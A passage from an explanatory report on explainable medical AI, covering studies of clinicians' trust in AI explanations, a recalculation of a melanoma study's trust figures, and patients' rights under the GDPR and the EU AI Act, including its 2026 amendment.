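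The explanation also made people feel that they understood more, but this feeling can be as mistaken about an algorithm as about a doctor. A few sentences are unlikely to teach anyone enough to notice a wrong diagnosis.

### Whether explanations raise clinicians' trust

Clinicians need a different kind of explanation because they have to decide whether to act on a particular result. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), a review in *JMIR AI*, describes the aim as enough trust for clinicians to feel comfortable using AI, but not so much that they follow it against their own better judgement. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarises the review's findings as mixed. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations can increase trust, while confusing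 or demanding ones, or ones that don't suit the task, can leave it unchanged or reduce it.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a newer review, reports more favourable results. Explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments, had mixed results in seven, had no effect in one and reduced trust in one. The researchers attributed the reduction to explanations that highlighted the wrong part of the image. Of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, 23 reported better diagnoses.

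Counting studies in this way gives a small study as much weight as a large one. The size of the gains also varies, and the largest may not come from explanations. In one study, examples that illustrated the AI's reasoning raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the clinicians got the AI's help as well as its explanations, so the help alone may account for much of the gain. Four of the 34 studies found no significant change. In one of those, emergency physicians saw the AI's predictions but kept their own diagnoses.

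#### Trust in a melanoma detector

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians judged images of skin lesions with an AI's diagnosis and rated their trust in it, then did the same with the AI's explanations added. The paper reports that explanations increased trust by 17.52% on average (95% confidence interval 13.74% to 21.6%), but the result depends heavily on how researchers calculate trust.

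Other figures in the study suggest that the average score barely moved. Across both phases, clinicians' trust averaged 7.55 in the 2,684 cases where they agreed with the AI and 4.8 in the 744 where they disagreed:

average for both phases = (2,684 × 7.55 + 744 × 4.8) / 3,428 = 6.95

In the phase with explanations, the averages were 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it wasn't. If the average was 6.95 across both phases and 6.95 in the second, it must have been about 6.95 in the first.

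The discrepancy probably arises because the 17.52% is an average of the percentage changes for each image. Such an average can be positive even when the average score hasn't changed. If one clinician's trust goes from 4 to 8 (+100%) and another's from 8 to 4 (−50%), the average change is +25%, but the average score is still 6. Explanations probably raised trust where it had been low and lowered it in some other cases.

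Agreement mattered much more, since clinicians' trust was 2.75 points higher when the AI confirmed their own diagnosis. The AI's confidence did not affect their trust, although a diagnosis that the AI marks as uncertain deserves less of it. Trust that depends on agreement rather than on the AI's confidence does little to prevent overreliance.

#### Trust earned in use

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that clinicians in HIV care wanted to know why an AI system had flagged a patient as high-risk, but mostly when its prediction didn't fit their own judgement. They said they would need to use the system alongside their existing routine for a while, and come to trust it, before it replaced any part of that routine. Explanations on request would suit them better than explanations attached to every result, which take time to read and which people may learn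 to skip.

These studies measure trust in a tool that researchers supplied, so they don't show which tools clinicians take up in ordinary work. The surveys of workers and the public suggest that clinicians will adopt AI first for paperwork, then for advice on diagnosis and treatment, and last for making decisions. The HIV clinicians fit the middle of that order, because they were open to advice from AI but unwilling to hand over their judgement. But if hospitals do adopt AI for notes before they adopt it for diagnosis, attitudes may not be the reason. Anyone can correct a typing error in a letter, and software for letters faces fewer legal requirements than software that diagnoses.

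### The right to a human decider

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, comes closest to giving people a right to have a human decide. Since May 2018 it has let people refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses health data. If the decision was automated on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

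The word "solely" in Article 22 limits the right a great deal. If a doctor considers the software's recommendation and then makes up her own mind, the right doesn't apply. Most people prefer this arrangement, so in practice the right mainly protects them against the one they like least, in which the software decides alone. A doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it is a harder case, because a hospital could hardly claim that she had made the decision.

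### Which medical systems the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems by risk. Medical software can qualify as "high-risk" under the Act in two ways, and which one applies determines what patients can ask for.

Most diagnostic software follows the product route. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product. Guidance from the MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group on medical devices, counts devices in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, but not the simplest devices or those that a hospital makes for its own use.

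The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists the uses, and in healthcare they are mostly decisions about who gets what. They include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls and emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples from emergency care:

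- A system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically is high-risk.
- A chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is, again without diagnosing anyone, is high-risk.
- A system that only transcribes emergency calls is not, and neither is one that schedules appointments or estimates recovery times so that staff can plan beds.

Triage software that does assess patients clinically may count as a medical device. The draft guidelines then send it down the product route.

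The European Commission treats an AI system that decides who may have preventive screening as high-risk, but not one that only identifies people who need preventive care. The second kind becomes high-risk if a hospital uses the resulting list to decide who comes first.

Under the draft guidelines, only a system's purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III. This conflicts with the view, which many survey respondents seem to hold, that a human reviewer makes a system less risky. Human involvement can help a developer show that the software does only a narrow or preparatory task, but adding a reviewer can't by itself take triage software out of the high-risk category.

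### Human oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

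Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't give patients a right to a human decision. A system could act on its own in every case and still comply, as long as someone could step in effectively. The article requires people to confirm each result only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and even there it allows exceptions. Kramer and colleagues found that people were no more willing to let a computer decide when a human could override it, so this kind of oversight may not reassure the public much.

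People can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming the bias in the Act. A hospital can show that it warned its staff far more easily than that the warning improved their decisions.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the user of the AI system, such as a hospital, must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the AI's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions a human made with an AI's advice.

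The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III. A patient can use it if she is refused a public health service after an AI assessed her application, but not if a doctor missed her cancer on the advice of a diagnostic device. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help with the missed cancer either, because a doctor made the decision. National rules on informed consent may still require the doctor to explain the diagnosis.

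Emergency triage software that is also a medical device may fall under both annexes, which the Act allows. The draft guidelines don't settle whether patients triaged by it have the right to an explanation.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already gives people a right to an explanation. The research programme AlgoSoc takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR, which entitles people to information about automated decisions. If so, Article 86 matters most where a human made the decision with AI advice and the GDPR gives no such right.

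| Rule | What it gives the patient | Medical uses it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A right to refuse certain fully automated decisions | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No individual right, but a system that people can oversee and stop | Uses in Annex III, and medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (devices) |
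| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Uses in Annex III only | 2 August 2026 |

### The 2026 changes

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

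The amendment did not change Article 86, so the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. It may have little practical effect yet, because Article 86 covers high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk under Annex III don't apply until December 2027. A hospital could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Two patients could therefore have different rights because one hospital bought its software a year earlier than the other.

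Medical devices were also nearly removed from the scope of most of the AI Act's direct requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposed simplifying the device rules and changing the AI Act's list of product laws. As quoted by CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, the proposal would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. CPME asked for the law to stay stable. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written while members of the European Parliament were considering a similar change, warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations.

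The July amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so Article 14 will still apply to those devices. But the amendment also lets the Commission limit several requirements, including Article 14, where a product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to identify those cases.

### What a hospital can conclude

Patients will probably accept software that flags suspicious moles if a dermatologist makes the diagnosis. Bonezzi advises having physicians "verify and endorse" what the AI recommends, according to a summary by New York University's Stern School of Business. But a doctor's endorsement may reassure patients even if the doctor verified nothing, so a hospital that introduces the software needs separate evidence that the verification works.

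A hospital could ask dermatologists to record their own diagnosis before they see the software's, and compare both with the biopsies. That would show how often they overrule the software and how often they are right to. If they mostly overrule it when it's correct, their final say is harming patients, and the hospital should let them overrule it only in the kinds of cases where they do better. Otherwise it should give them enough time to check the software's diagnoses and disagree. A doctor who has 30 seconds per image can't check much, yet Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments suggest that people would blame her more than if she had worked with a human colleague.

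Allocating emergency beds needs a different arrangement, because no test comparable to a biopsy can show whether a bed went to the right patient. Estimating each patient's chance of recovery is a technical task that software can do, but deciding how much weight to give that chance against, say, time spent waiting is a moral question. People who answer to the public should set the priority rule, and the clinician on duty should be able to depart from it for a stated reason. More accurate predictions would not be a reason to give either job to software.

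Researchers disagree about whether clinical AI must be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects several arguments, including that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of each result if they know the technology is accurate and reliable. Another is that patients trust technology their doctors recommend, though critics reply that trust doesn't transfer so easily. The first argument is largely right for the mole detector, since the hospital can measure its accuracy, but much weaker for bed allocation.

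The hospital should therefore decide what each explanation is for before buying the software. A patient choosing whether to use the mole detector needs a short account of how it works and how accurate it is. The dermatologist needs reasons she can call up when she disagrees with it, and the hospital should judge those by whether she catches more of its errors, not by whether she trusts it more. A patient who didn't get a bed needs to know what part the software played, what counted against them, and who can change the decision. Article 86 covers the first two, but a patient can do little with them without knowing who can change the decision.
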